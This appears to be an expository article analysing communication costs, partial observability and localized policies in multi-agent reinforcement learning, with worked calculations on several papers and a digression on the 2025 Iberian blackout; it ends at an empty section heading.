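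In 2ReCom, Li and colleagues' method, each agent sends a vector of 64 numbers on a round trip through the agents it can see. Each of them updates the vector using its memory of past observations, and the sender then uses the result to choose an action. Li and colleagues compared 2ReCom with three other communication methods (ATOC, BicNet and CommNet) and two methods without messages, MADDPG and DDPG. MADDPG, which Lowe and colleagues introduced, has critics that use all agents' observations during training, while in DDPG every agent learns alone.

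| Method | Messages during execution | Reward per agent and episode |
|---|---|---|
| 2ReCom | yes | −170.5 |
| ATOC | yes | −228.7 |
| MADDPG | no | −303.1 |
| BicNet | yes | −334.2 |
| CommNet | yes | −339.0 |
| DDPG | no | −378.8 |

The best of the four communication methods cut the loss by 44 percent compared with MADDPG, but two did worse than MADDPG. Li and colleagues attribute the worse results to a lack of control over who communicates with whom. They report the same pattern for predator–prey, where ten predators chased five targets that moved twice as fast. Each predator saw the three nearest predators and the three nearest targets, and the targets followed fixed policies trained beforehand.

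These results do not show how much of the improvement came from communication making up for what agents could not see. Li and colleagues did not run the 20-agent task with unlimited range, so there is no score for agents that see everything to compare against. 2ReCom also gives agents a memory, which could help even without messages, for example by letting them estimate velocities or remember landmarks that are no longer among the nearest three.

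Another experiment in the same paper suggests that communication does more than make up for what agents can't see. In a task where six hunters deliver treasures to two banks and all agents can see each other's positions, 2ReCom still beat MADDPG and scored about 7.3, while the other communication methods scored below 6.

The navigation reward also differs from the original. It penalises each agent for its distance to the nearest landmark and for its own collisions, both of which depend only on what is nearby. Under the original team reward, an agent might have to cross the map to cover a landmark that no other agent can reach, so information about distant agents should be more useful.

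Li and colleagues do not report how much the agents communicate, but the design allows a rough count. If the three visible agents can pass the vector directly to each other, a round trip takes four transmissions, so 20 agents would make 80 transmissions and send 5,120 numbers per step. If every agent instead sent its position and velocity directly to each of the others, they would make 380 transmissions but send only 1,520 numbers. The learned messages therefore need fewer transmissions but more than three times as many numbers, and an agent has to wait for four transmissions in a row before it can act.

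Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* documentation for the newer MPE2 package now includes settings that limit sight to a chosen number of nearest agents and landmarks. It describes cooperative navigation as "generally solvable" under such limits, because agents can learn to cover nearby landmarks greedily, but gives no scores. For a related task, Farama Foundation's *Simple Adversary* documentation warns that limited sight may make a solution impossible. There, the team has to cover every landmark at once so that an opponent cannot tell which one is the target. How much an agent loses by not seeing far thus depends on what the reward requires. (Both pages call the default setting "full observability", although the observation in cooperative navigation lacks the other agents' velocities.)

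### A goal that only one agent knows

In the speaker–listener task, which Lowe and colleagues call cooperative communication, a listener has to move to one of three landmarks but does not know which, and better sensors would not help. A speaker knows the target but can't move. In the Farama Foundation's code for *Simple Speaker Listener*, the speaker observes three numbers that encode the target's colour. The listener observes 11 numbers: two for its own velocity, six for the landmarks' relative positions and three for the speaker's latest message.

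The target stays the same for the whole episode, so a single message containing one of three symbols (less than two bits) is enough if the listener remembers it. A listener without memory needs the symbol repeated at every step.

Learning what the symbols mean is much harder than sending them. Lowe and colleagues found that several standard methods, including DDPG, failed to learn the task in 25,000 episodes. The listener learned to ignore the speaker and moved to the middle of the landmarks. The researchers suggest that the agents lack a consistent learning signal, because the speaker is punished even for the right symbol if the listener goes the wrong way. With MADDPG, the listener reached the target 84 percent of the time.

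The same two methods performed much more similarly in cooperative navigation with two agents, where both can see almost everything. MADDPG agents got only slightly closer to the landmarks than DDPG agents, though they collided about half as often. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that private information makes independent learning much harder, a difficulty that neither the number of bits nor the size of the state predicts.

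### Two meanings of a shared state space

The 2022 paper on localized policies gives a shared state space as a second reason why agents in these tasks may not need to communicate their states. Sharing a state space can mean that the agents all see one common state, as in cooperative navigation, or that each agent acts in its own copy of the same world, where the possible states are the same but what happens to one agent doesn't affect the others.

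In *Provably Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Fully Decentralized Communication*, Lidard, Madhushani and Leonard (2021) study agents that each act in a separate copy of the environment. Each agent's next state and reward depend only on its own state and action. The agents don't observe the global state, but this does no harm because an agent never needs to know where the others are, during training or afterwards.

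Messages still speed up learning. At every step, an agent sends its neighbours a record of its state, action, reward and next state, and they pass it on across a limited number of links. The receivers learn from the record as if they had taken the step themselves, which works because all copies follow the same rules.

Lidard and colleagues measure the benefit of communication by regret, the total reward that agents lose during learning compared with the best policy. Let M be the number of agents, S the number of states in one copy, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and T the number of steps each agent takes. Without messages, the bound on the group's regret grows as M√(H⁴SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. If every agent's records reach all the others, the bound grows as √(MH⁴SAT), so each agent's share is smaller by a factor of √M, or half as large with four agents.

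On a sparse graph, the improvement depends on how far records travel. The main term of the bound contains an extra factor √χ, where χ is the smallest number of groups needed to include every agent, if records must be able to pass between any two members of a group. Four agents on a line need four groups if they send nothing, two if records travel one or two links, and one if records travel three. In this case, letting records travel a second link adds messages without improving the term.

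Lidard and colleagues tested the method on a modified version of cooperative navigation. Four agents were connected in a line, and each was rewarded only according to its distance from its own landmark. The landmarks were in roughly the same place, but the agents started from different corners. After training, the agents at the two ends of the line swapped starting positions. Both did better if records had travelled all three links, because each had then learned from the other's experience in its new corner.

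Each agent in this experiment has 10,000 local states, a ten-by-ten grid of positions combined with a ten-by-ten grid of velocities. The four agents together have 10¹⁶ joint states, but no agent needs a table of them because the copies don't interact.

This shortcut doesn't work in the original cooperative navigation task, because agents can collide and they share a reward. On the same grid, three agents would have 10¹² joint states, even with the landmarks fixed. Cooperative navigation therefore also has the exponential growth that the 2022 paper associates with more general settings, although its agents don't need to send each other their states.

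### Do standard benchmarks test partial observability?

If hidden information matters in a task, agents that remember past observations should often do better than agents that react only to the current one. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, tested this in 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. They trained policies with and without memory, with ten random seeds per setting. They counted memory as useful if it raised the reward by a statistically significant amount and the policy's actions depended on the past in ways the current observation could not explain.

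Memory was useful in 16 of the 37 scenarios (43 percent). These included all 12 combat maps modelled on the game StarCraft, one of five robot-control tasks, and all three particle tasks that Tessera and colleagues tested. Memory raised the median reward by 2.5 in cooperative navigation and by 14.8 in the speaker–listener task, but the two reward scales are not directly comparable. Tessera and colleagues list training settings for predator–prey but report no results for it.

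The gain in cooperative navigation confirms that a single frame leaves out useful information. The missing velocities are an obvious candidate, since an agent can recover them by remembering one frame. Tessera and colleagues favour another explanation, that agents use each other's past behaviour to avoid heading for the same landmark. One agent's history was more useful for predicting another's actions in this task than in the other two particle tasks. Repeating the test with the four velocities added to the observation would help distinguish the two explanations.

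Memory did not help in any of the five original layouts of Overcooked, a cooking game, as one would expect when all agents see the whole kitchen. But it also made no significant difference in Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards. Tessera and colleagues note that the algorithms they used failed to exploit memory there. Testing whether memory helps can therefore show that hidden information matters, but a negative result does not prove that agents see everything they need.

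Agents can do well without observing anything. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, had four agents predict each other's actions for a shared reward. Agents that saw their neighbours' previous actions scored between 9.6 and 10.0. Blind agents, which received no observations, scored between 8.9 and 9.2 because the group settled on fixed patterns of actions during training. Replacing two of the four agents with partners that followed a different fixed rule reduced the scores of all versions to between 4.0 and 4.8. Blind agents also earned substantial rewards in some of the robot-control tasks. A high score without messages can therefore come from habits the agents formed together in training, even if none of them can see the state.

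## A spreading process on a line: what it costs to tell every agent everything

In cooperative navigation and predator–prey, all agents move in one plane, where each can see the others. Zhang and colleagues tested their 2022 localized policies on a problem where agents have no such view. The agents sit on a line, each with its own state, and something harmful, such as a disease or a leaked secret, spreads from neighbour to neighbour. The problem is simple enough to calculate exactly how much communication full observability would require.

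### The rules

Each agent i has two binary variables. The first, xᵢ, is 1 while the spread is at agent i. The second, yᵢ, is 1 while agent i has protection. At each step, the agent either does nothing or tries to protect itself. The variables then change as follows:

- If xᵢ or the x of a direct neighbour is 1, the next xᵢ is 1 with probability 1 − p₁. Otherwise it is 0.
- If yᵢ is 1, the next yᵢ is 1 with probability 1 − p₂, whatever the agent does.
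- If yᵢ is 0 and the agent tries to protect itself, the next yᵢ is 1 with probability p_eff(1 − p₂). If the agent does nothing, yᵢ stays 0.

Each step, an agent earns one point unless the spread is at its position and it is unprotected. It also earns one point for doing nothing, or 1 − c for trying to protect itself. The team's reward is the average over all agents.

Under these rules, no action affects x, and one agent's protection doesn't help another, although Zhang and colleagues describe the agents as working together to control the spread. The agents are like people taking a medicine that keeps them well but doesn't stop them from infecting others. Each could maximise its own part of the reward separately, needing only a warning from the others.

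### What a warning is worth

An attempt at protection can fail, so it may help to start before the spread arrives. If each attempt worked with probability 0.4 and protection never lapsed, one attempt would succeed 40 percent of the time and three attempts 78 percent. But every attempt costs c, protection does lapse, and the spread may die out before it arrives. An agent therefore benefits from knowing how near the spread is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best policy should depend on other agents' states, and they expect policies with a short view to do much worse than the global optimum.

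How far ahead an agent should look depends on the numbers. Suppose an unprotected agent makes one attempt now and none later. Let q = 1 − p₂ be the probability that protection survives a step, and P(k) the probability that the spread is at the agent k steps from now. The attempt's expected return is

p_eff [ γq P(1) + γ²q² P(2) + γ³q³ P(3) + … ]

If the nearest case is d links away, the first d − 1 terms are zero, because the spread crosses at most one link per step.

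The experiments used p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.7, p_eff = 0.4, c = 0.3 and γ = 0.95. This makes q = 0.3, and P(k) cannot exceed 0.4. The return is therefore at most 0.064, about a fifth of the cost. Taken literally, these settings make protection not worth its cost even when the spread is right next to the agent, so a warning has no value.

The settings make more sense if 0.6 and 0.7 are the probabilities that the variables stay at 1, though the published formulas have them the other way round. In that case, an attempt returns about 0.4 if the spread is at one direct neighbour, which is more than it costs. If the only case is two links away, it returns about 0.2, so the agent should wait. Even with cases two links away on both sides, the return stays below 0.3. A warning from a direct neighbour is then valuable, but one from further away is not. A cheaper action would make earlier attempts worthwhile.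 (The training objective also includes a bonus for random behaviour, so the best probability of acting can still shift a little with the states of distant agents.)

### States and bits

The counts from here to the end of the navigation example are new calculations from the published set-ups, not figures from the papers. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on lines of 5, 8, 10 and 15 agents; the table shows three of these sizes.

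| | 5 agents | 8 agents | 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global states | 1,024 | 65,536 | 1.07 billion |
| States of an agent and its two neighbours | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Bits per step to tell every agent every state | 40 | 112 | 420 |
| Bits per step to tell only direct neighbours | 16 | 28 | 56 |
| Steps for news to travel from end to end | 4 | 7 | 14 |

A local state has four possible values, so it takes two bits to send. With eight agents, each local state has to cross all seven links once to reach every agent, for a total of 8 × 7 × 2 = 112 bits. If agents send their local states only to their direct neighbours, each link carries two local states, for a total of 7 × 2 × 2 = 28 bits.

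For n agents, there are 4ⁿ global states, but giving every agent the full global state takes only 2n(n − 1) bits per step. Going from eight agents to fifteen multiplies the number of global states by 16,384 and the traffic by 3.75.

The exponential growth makes policy and critic tables hard to store and learn. A policy table that stores one probability of acting for each global state takes about 4.3 gigabytes per agent with fifteen agents, at four bytes per entry. A critic table with a value for every state and joint action has 16.8 million entries for eight agents and 35 trillion for fifteen. The agents also need experience to fill these tables. At one step per second, visiting every global state once would take at least 18 hours with eight agents and 34 years with fifteen.

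The amount of communication can also grow exponentially, but only if agents exchange what they have learned about the global state. If eight agents sent their whole critic tables to their direct neighbours, they would send 235 million numbers in one round. Kar and colleagues' agents avoided this by sending only the entry for the current state and action. The 2022 paper's remark about "huge communication costs" would be correct if agents exchanged whole tables. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues treat storage and communication as separate problems, saying that a policy for the global state needs too many parameters to store and that collecting every agent's state is often hard in a large network.

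These agents need fewer than 112 bits. Since one agent's protection doesn't affect another, they can leave y out of their messages and send 56 bits. Each agent then has to distinguish only 512 situations, given by eight values of x and its own y. With fifteen agents, leaving out the others' y reduces the number of situations from 1.07 billion to 65,536. If each agent needs only the distance to the nearest case, it could tell the next agent how far back that case is, which takes three bits per message and 42 bits in total.

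These savings may make little difference in practice. Whether agents pass on everything or only their own state, each sends one message per step to each neighbour, or 14 messages in all. If every message has a 160-bit header, the minimum in version 4 of the Internet Protocol, the total is 2,352 bits when agents pass on everything and 2,268 bits when they pass on only their own state, a difference of less than 4 percent.

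### News that travels as fast as the spread

If a message takes one step to cross a link, the agent at one end of an eight-agent line learns about the other end seven steps late. At any moment, it has its neighbour's state from one step ago, the next agent's from two steps ago, and so on. Sending the 112 bits therefore reproduces full observability only if messages can cross all seven links within one environment step.

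The delay matters because the spread, like the news, can cross one link per step. If the spread starts at one end and advances at every opportunity, both reach each agent at the same time, too late for protection. Over long distances, the news usually arrives first because the spread often stalls. With the published settings, the chance that the spread crosses seven links in seven steps is 0.4⁷, or about one in 600. But it has a 40 percent chance of crossing a single link in one step, so a warning from a direct neighbour is often too late. The 2022 paper avoids this problem in its localized policies by assuming that each agent sees the current states of all agents within κ links.

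A different network can reduce the delay without reducing the traffic. If one agent had a direct link to each of the other seven, every state would reach all the agents within two steps. Each state would still cross seven links, for a total of 112 bits across all eight states.

### Positions or critic parameters?

Agents that see the global state may still send a lot of data. In the ten-agent navigation experiment from 2018, Zhang and colleagues let every agent see all positions, so the agents exchanged only what their learning algorithm required.

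Suppose instead that each agent knew only its own position and had to report it to the rest. Each position is two numbers and must cross nine links to reach all ten agents. These links form a spanning tree, a set of links that connects everyone without loops. The agents would therefore send 10 × 2 × 9 = 180 numbers per step to share all ten positions. They would need to share the landmarks' coordinates at most once per episode, because the landmarks don't move.

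The critic is much larger. It takes the 40 numbers of the state as input and has one hidden layer of 24 units and a single output. The hidden layer has 40 × 24 + 24 parameters and the output has 24 + 1, for a total of 1,009. The communication graph links 40 percent of the 45 pairs of agents, or 18 pairs. If agents exchange critic parameters in both directions over each link, they send 18 × 2 × 1,009 = 36,324 numbers per step.

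That is about 200 times as many numbers as sending the positions would take, and it is a lower bound because agents in Algorithm 2 also exchange reward models and running averages, and the critic in Algorithm 1 needs additional inputs for the joint action. Assuming that every agent sees the state therefore removed the smaller of the two communication loads.

After training, the agents no longer need their critics but still need each other's positions, so the comparison changes. Training lasted at most 200 episodes of 1,000 steps, so the agents sent up to 7.3 billion critic parameters in a test run. At 180 numbers per step, sharing positions would take about 40 million steps to reach that total, or about a month and a half for robots that act ten times per second.

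Delay also matters less for critics than for positions. A critic that arrives a few steps late still contains most of what the sender has learned, whereas an old position may lead to a collision. A team with plenty of bandwidth but high latency might therefore find it easier to share 36,000 parameters than 180 coordinates.

### A power grid where delay was the limit

The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how little time there can be for messages in a real network. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by a panel of European grid operators and regulators, traces it to several interacting causes, including poor voltage control. Power plants disconnected automatically when the voltage became too high. Many had been absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work, which helped keep the voltage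 down. Their disconnection therefore raised the voltage for the remaining plants and made further disconnections more likely.

At 12:32:57, the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation near Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and one second after that another 928 megawatts across five provinces. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada loss, all alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

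Operators had shunt reactors, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, but about 42 percent of the reactors' capacity was disconnected at 12:32, and staff could not switch it on by hand in time. According to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, the automated tools that help operators assess the grid typically run every five or ten minutes, or when an event triggers them. On a five-minute schedule, the whole 24-second sequence could fall between two runs.

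Operators also couldn't see part of the state. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that they could do little to monitor or control solar installations below one megawatt. Just before the collapse, net demand in the local grids rose by about 317 megawatts, which the panel attributes partly to rooftop systems switching themselves off. pv magazine adds that operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

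Bandwidth need not prevent a control centre from seeing these installations. If a million rooftop systems each sent it a 32-bit voltage reading every second, the readings would total 32 megabits per second before headers, which a household broadband connection can carry. Full observability for each agent would require sending every system every other system's reading, which would take about 32 terabits per second, a million times as much.

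But a central overview helps only if someone or something can act on it within seconds. The panel recommends real-time monitoring of reactive power and automatic switching of shunt reactors. It also wants generators to adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, instead of keeping it in fixed proportion to their output. A generator can measure the voltage at its own connection, so it can react without waiting for a message. Faster information alone might not have prevented the blackout, since the panel's simulations suggest the grid needed larger reserves of reactive power.

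### Households where privacy is the limit

Even a short message can reveal too much when agents control household batteries. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (Liu, Giraldo and colleagues, 2025) studies batteries that charge or discharge to keep a local grid's voltage within limits. A central learner would need synchronised readings from all smart meters, which would add traffic and expose sensitive information about residents.

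Liu and colleagues instead let each battery's agent learn from its own meter. The meter treats the rest of the grid as a single voltage source E behind a single impedance Z, which it estimates from two successive readings of voltage V and current I:

Z = (V₁ − V₂) / (I₂ − I₁) and E = V₁ + Z I₁

In a simplified example, the voltage falls from 230 to 228 volts as the current rises from 10 to 20 amperes. The meter calculates an impedance of 0.2 ohms and a source voltage of 232 volts, and predicts 226 volts at 30 amperes. The agent can then practise on this model without data from the neighbours.

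The estimate assumes that the rest of the grid stays the same between the two readings. Liu and colleagues therefore add corrections for the resulting errors, including a neural network that learns how strongly the grid responds to the battery. Training each agent alone also creates a coordination problem. If many batteries discharge together in response to the same low voltage, they can push it too high. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add a step that adjusts each battery's action while the system runs.

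## Localized policy iteration: acting on the states of near neighbours

How much an agent loses by ignoring distant agents depends on how fast influence fades along the network. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) calculated this for networks in which influence moves one link per time step. Localized policy iteration, the 2022 algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, builds on this result.

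### How fast influence fades

In Qu and colleagues' model, an agent's next local state depends on its own action, its current state and the current states of its direct neighbours. Its reward lies between 0 and r̄ and depends only on its own state and action, and its policy uses only its own state. One of their examples is an epidemic in which people catch the disease only from direct contacts.

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted reward that agent i can expect if the team starts in global state s with joint action a and follows its policies afterwards. Suppose two starting points are identical within κ links of agent i but differ further away. At step 0, agent i has the same state and action in both cases, so it earns the same reward. At step 1, its state depends on where its direct neighbours started, and at step t on where agents up to t links away started. The difference therefore cannot reach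 agent i before step κ + 1. From then on, the expected reward can differ by at most r̄ per step:

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s′, a′)| ≤ γ^(κ+1) r̄ + γ^(κ+2) r̄ + … = γ^(κ+1) r̄ / (1 − γ)

For r̄ = 1, the bound takes these values:

| κ | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 6.56 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 4.78 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 3.14 |

An agent's value is at most 2 when γ = 0.5 and 10 when γ = 0.9. To bring the bound below 1 percent of that maximum, κ must be at least 6 when γ = 0.5 and 43 when γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.95, the discount factor used in the experiments on the spreading process, κ must be at least 89.

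The bound relies only on discounting, which gives distant effects little weight because they arrive late, even if they are strong. Influence often also weakens as it spreads. Qu and colleagues show that if each agent's state and action settle into their long-run distribution at a rate m per step, whatever the starting point, the factor per link falls from γ to γm. With γ = 0.9 and m = 0.5, the factor is 0.45. Without discounting, delay no longer reduces the weight of distant effects, so *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) adds a condition under which disturbances die out as they spread.

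### Smaller value tables

If the states of distant agents hardly change an agent's value, the agent can leave them out of its critic. A truncated value function Q̂ᵢ has one entry for each combination of states and actions within κ links of agent i. Each entry can be any weighted average of the true values over the states and actions further away. Those true values differ by at most the bound above, so the average is within that bound of each of them.

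In Qu and colleagues' algorithm, each agent learns such a table by ordinary temporal-difference learning, as if its neighbourhood were the whole system. It then changes its policy in the direction that raises the values in the tables of all agents within κ links. Agents exchange messages only within that range and only during training. With κ = 0, each agent learns without communicating.

The algorithm is guaranteed to bring the policies close to a stationary point, where small changes yield almost no improvement. Such a point can be far from the best own-state policies, which can themselves be far from the best policies that use the global state.

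Qu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a line of eight agents with γ = 0.7. Only agent 1 can earn a reward, and each of the others can help keep its left neighbour in the rewarding state. The gap to the optimum shrank exponentially as κ rose to 4, with most of the reduction coming from the first link, and then levelled off. The researchers attribute the levelling off to noise and to the difficulty of learning larger tables.

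The transition probabilities explain why. If all agents act optimally, a change in agent 4's state alters agent 1's value by only 0.7³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.014, compared with the general bound of 1.14 for this distance, because most links pass on only a fifth of the change. With κ = 2, the team loses little even though agents 4 to 8 get no learning signal from the system's only reward.

This test shows how large a neighbourhood the critic should use. It can't show what agents lose by acting only on their own states, because the best policy on this line is to choose the same action in every state.

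A second test had 36 wireless users on a six-by-six grid, where users lose data packets if their neighbours transmit to the same access point at the same time. Agents with κ = 1 clearly did better than agents that learned alone, and agents with κ = 2 did a little better still. The algorithm also beat a standard random-access protocol that used the success probability of each access point, information the agents did not have.

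### Why a wider view breaks the bound

Now suppose the policies use the global state, and agent 1 on an eight-agent line protects itself whenever it sees the disease at agent 8. A change in agent 8's starting state can then alter agent 1's action at step 1, six steps before any physical influence could arrive. Only the reward at step 0 is certain to stay the same, so the bound becomes γr̄/(1 − γ) at every distance. For γ = 0.9 and r̄ = 1, the bound is 9.

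A limited view weakens the bound by degrees. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces*, consider policies that see κ_π links far, in a model where an agent's next state also depends on its neighbours' actions. Influence can then cross κ_π + 1 links per step, and the guaranteed factor per link rises from γ to γ^(1/(κ_π+1)). For γ = 0.9, it is 0.95 if agents see their direct neighbours and 0.97 if they see three links far. (When only the agent's own action affects its next state, seeing direct neighbours does no such harm: *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) keeps the factor γ.)

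This makes it hard to judge how good localized policies are. The natural benchmark is the best policy that uses the global state, and the delay argument does not establish decay with distance for such a policy.

### Policies whose dependence fades

Zhang and colleagues solve this by limiting how strongly a policy may react to distant states, without forbidding it to see them. Let Zᵢⱼ be the largest change in agent i's action probabilities that a change in agent j's state alone can cause. They consider policies that satisfy

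Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ (d(i, j) + 1)^μ ≤ ½

for every agent i, where d(i, j) is the number of links between i and j. The same limit applies to the sum over i for every j. It follows that all agents more than κ links away can together shift agent i's action probabilities by at most ½/(κ + 1)^μ. With μ = 2, for example, everyone more than four links away can shift them by at most two percentage points.

The optimal policy has to satisfy this condition too, or the comparison is worthless. An ordinary optimal policy may not. If two actions are almost equally good, a tiny change in value caused by a distant state can flip the choice from one to the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularization, to the objective:

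J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(t) − τ log ζ(a(t) | s(t)) ) ]

Here r is the average of the agents' rewards, ζ is the joint policy, and τ is the weight of the bonus. The best policy now spreads its choices over the actions and shifts them gradually as values change. The larger τ is, the less these choices depend on any state.

The proof follows exact policy iteration, an idealized procedure that alternates between calculating the current policy's value function and finding the best policy for that value function. It starts with a policy in which the influence of other agents' states fades with distance, such as uniformly random actions, and shows that both steps of each round preserve this fading.

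The value functions come first. A distant state can affect an agent through the physical links or through the policies. Let Cᵢⱼ be the largest change in the distribution of agent i's next state that a change in agent j's current state can cause. (Cᵢᵢ also includes changes in agent i's own action.) If each agent's entries in C add up to less than ½, and its entries in Z to at most ½, the total influence does not grow from one step to the next, and discounting keeps the sum over all steps finite. The proof obtains a limit ν′ on the total influence of all states and actions on an agent's value, which satisfies

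ν′ = r̄ + γ(r̄ + ν′) / (4(1 − γ)), so ν′ = r̄(4 − 3γ)/(4 − 5γ)

This solution is positive only for γ < 0.8, which is where the theorem's limit on γ comes from.

The second half of the round turns these values into a new policy. If τ is large enough, the new action probabilities change so little with the values that the policy again meets the limit of ½. The influence of other agents' states therefore fades with distance in every policy in the sequence, and also in the optimal policy to which the sequence converges.

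The last step truncates the optimal policy by having each agent replace the states of all agents more than κ links away with fixed default values. This barely changes the agent's action probabilities, so the team loses little reward.

### Theorem 1 and its conditions

The theorem assumes finite sets of local states and actions, and the transitions and rewards described at the start of this section. It has three further conditions, where A is the largest number of actions that any agent has:

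- γ < 0.8
- τ ≥ 6 r̄ A² e (4 − 3γ)/(4 − 5γ)
- Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ < ½ for every agent i, where the sum runs over agent i and its direct neighbours

Under these conditions, there is a κ-hop localized policy whose objective J falls short of the optimum by at most

r̄(4 − 3γ) / ((1 − γ)(4 − 5γ)) × 1/(κ + 1)^μ

The exponent μ is the base-2 logarithm of the smaller of two ratios: τ divided by its required minimum, and ½ divided by the largest interaction sum. The optimum here is the best any policy with access to the global state can achieve.

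An example shows how strict the conditions are. If r̄ = 1, γ = 0.5 and each agent has two actions, τ must be at least 6 × 4 × e × 5/3, or about 109. At this minimum, μ is 0, so the bound stays at 3.3 however large κ is, even though no policy's discounted reward can exceed 2. For μ = 1, τ must be twice this minimum and the interaction sum at most ¼. Even then, the bound does not fall below 0.1 until κ reaches 33.

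A weight of 109 makes the optimal policy almost random. With eight agents, random actions earn a bonus of 109 × 8 × ln 2 ≈ 603 per step, while the reward is at most 1. Zhang and colleagues show that the log-odds between two actions under the optimal policy are at most ν′/(nτ), here about 0.002, so each action has a probability between 49.95 and 50.05 percent in every state. Their inequality for comparing two policies also implies that agents who choose actions by tossing a fair coin fall short of the optimum by at most 0.003. A localized policy can therefore come close to the optimum in this example, but only because the optimal policy hardly depends on any agent's state.

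The limit on interaction also excludes many systems, because the sum includes Cᵢᵢ and so restricts how much an agent can influence itself. A robot that reliably moves to the next square when it decides to has a Cᵢᵢ close to 1, so it violates the condition even if it has no neighbours.

Zhang and colleagues consider the limit on γ an artefact of the proof. They believe the other two are hard to avoid and point to similar conditions in combinatorial optimization. The analysis may be loose partly because it limits how much a policy may react to distant states. When two actions are almost equally good, a distant state can switch the policy entirely from one to the other with little immediate loss. They also leave open whether the gap could shrink exponentially with κ, as it does in linear control problems with quadratic costs.

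### The algorithm and its messages

Theorem 1 shows that a good κ-hop policy exists. Localized policy iteration is a way to learn one without knowing the transition probabilities. It imitates exact policy iteration with truncated value functions, which cover the states and actions within β links. Each round goes as follows:

| Step | What agent i does | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Draws actions from its current κ-hop policy | States within κ links, at every time step |
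| Record | Stores nearby states and actions and its own reward | States and actions within β links, at every time step |
| Evaluate | Learns its truncated value function Q̂ᵢ from these records | Nothing |
| Combine | Adds up the value functions of nearby agents and divides by n | Q̂ⱼ from each agent j within κ links, once per round |
| Improve | Updates its policy several times | Current policies of agents within κ links, before each update |

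The value function of an agent j near the edge of agent i's view may involve agents that i can't see. Agent i then fills in default states and actions for them. It updates its policy by the rule

new πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∝ πᵢ(aᵢ | s)^(1−ητ) × exp(η × expected combined value of aᵢ)

where s contains only the states within κ links, η is a step size, and the expectation is over the other agents' current policies. With η = 1/τ, the old policy drops out, and each action's probability depends only on its expected value divided by τ.

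After training, agents need only the communication in the first row of the table. Each agent must still send its state at every step, but only to agents within κ links.

During training, the learned tables are by far the largest messages. In the spreading problem, an agent has four local states and two actions. If β = κ, the tables of an agent in the middle of a long line have these sizes:

| κ | Agents in view | Policy entries | Critic entries |
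|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 64 | 512 |
| 2 | 5 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 3 | 7 | 16,384 | 2.1 million |

Localization thus makes the growth exponential in the size of the neighbourhood instead of the number of agents. This helps on a line, where increasing κ by one adds at most two agents to the neighbourhood, but not when every agent is linked to every other, because the neighbourhood then covers the whole network at κ = 1.

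The agents can shorten some of these messages. With κ = 1, an agent uses only the entries of its neighbour's critic where the agent beyond its view has the default state and action, so the neighbour could send 64 numbers instead of 512.

Theorem 2 guarantees that the algorithm comes close to the global optimum with high probability if each round collects enough data. The error from the starting policy shrinks by a factor of γ per round, and the remaining gap falls polynomially as κ grows. The amount of data needed depends on how often the agents visit the rarest combination of states and actions within β links, so it grows with the size of the neighbourhood rather than the size of the network.

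The conditions are even stricter than for Theorem 1, and τ must be at least about 725 in the example above. The theorem also requires the critics to use information from much further away than the policies do. For κ = 1 on a line with γ = 0.5 and μ = 1, the prescribed β is 24 with the temporal-difference method that Zhang and colleagues analyse. To learn a policy that uses the states of direct neighbours, each agent would have to collect states and actions from up to 24 links away in both directions, which includes every agent on all the lines in the experiments.

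### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues ran the algorithm on the spreading process, with β equal to κ. They tried three entropy weights (0.02, 0.05 and 0.1) on a line of eight agents, then kept the weight fixed and compared lines of 5, 10 and 15 agents. They ran each experiment ten times, for 50 rounds each, and plotted the median and the middle half of the results.

For all three weights and all three sizes, a larger κ led to a higher total reward, including the entropy bonus, but slower convergence. The slower convergence is consistent with the growth of the tables, which gives the agents more entries to learn. For a given κ, learning took about as many rounds on long lines as on short ones, which is expected if the difficulty depends on the neighbourhood.

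None of these experiments meets the conditions of the theorems. The discount factor of 0.95 is above 0.8. Rewards in this problem go up to 2, so even with γ = 0.5 the entropy weight would have to be at least 217, over 2,000 times the largest value tested. The interaction between agents is also too strong. With the published settings, each direct neighbour contributes 0.4, so two neighbours alone exceed the limit of ½, and the agent's influence on itself adds 0.58. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some settings violate the bounds, and conclude that the algorithm should work on a larger class of problems than the theory covers and that the theory "could be conservative".

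The results support the first half of that conclusion, but they don't show that agents benefit from acting on distant states. Because β equals κ, a larger κ widens the critic's view as well as the policy's, so the improvement could come from better value estimates. Setting aside the entropy bonus, a warning from more than one link away has little or no value in this problem, which makes that explanation more plausible. Runs with a fixed β and a varying κ would separate the two effects.

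### Exact dependence instead of distance

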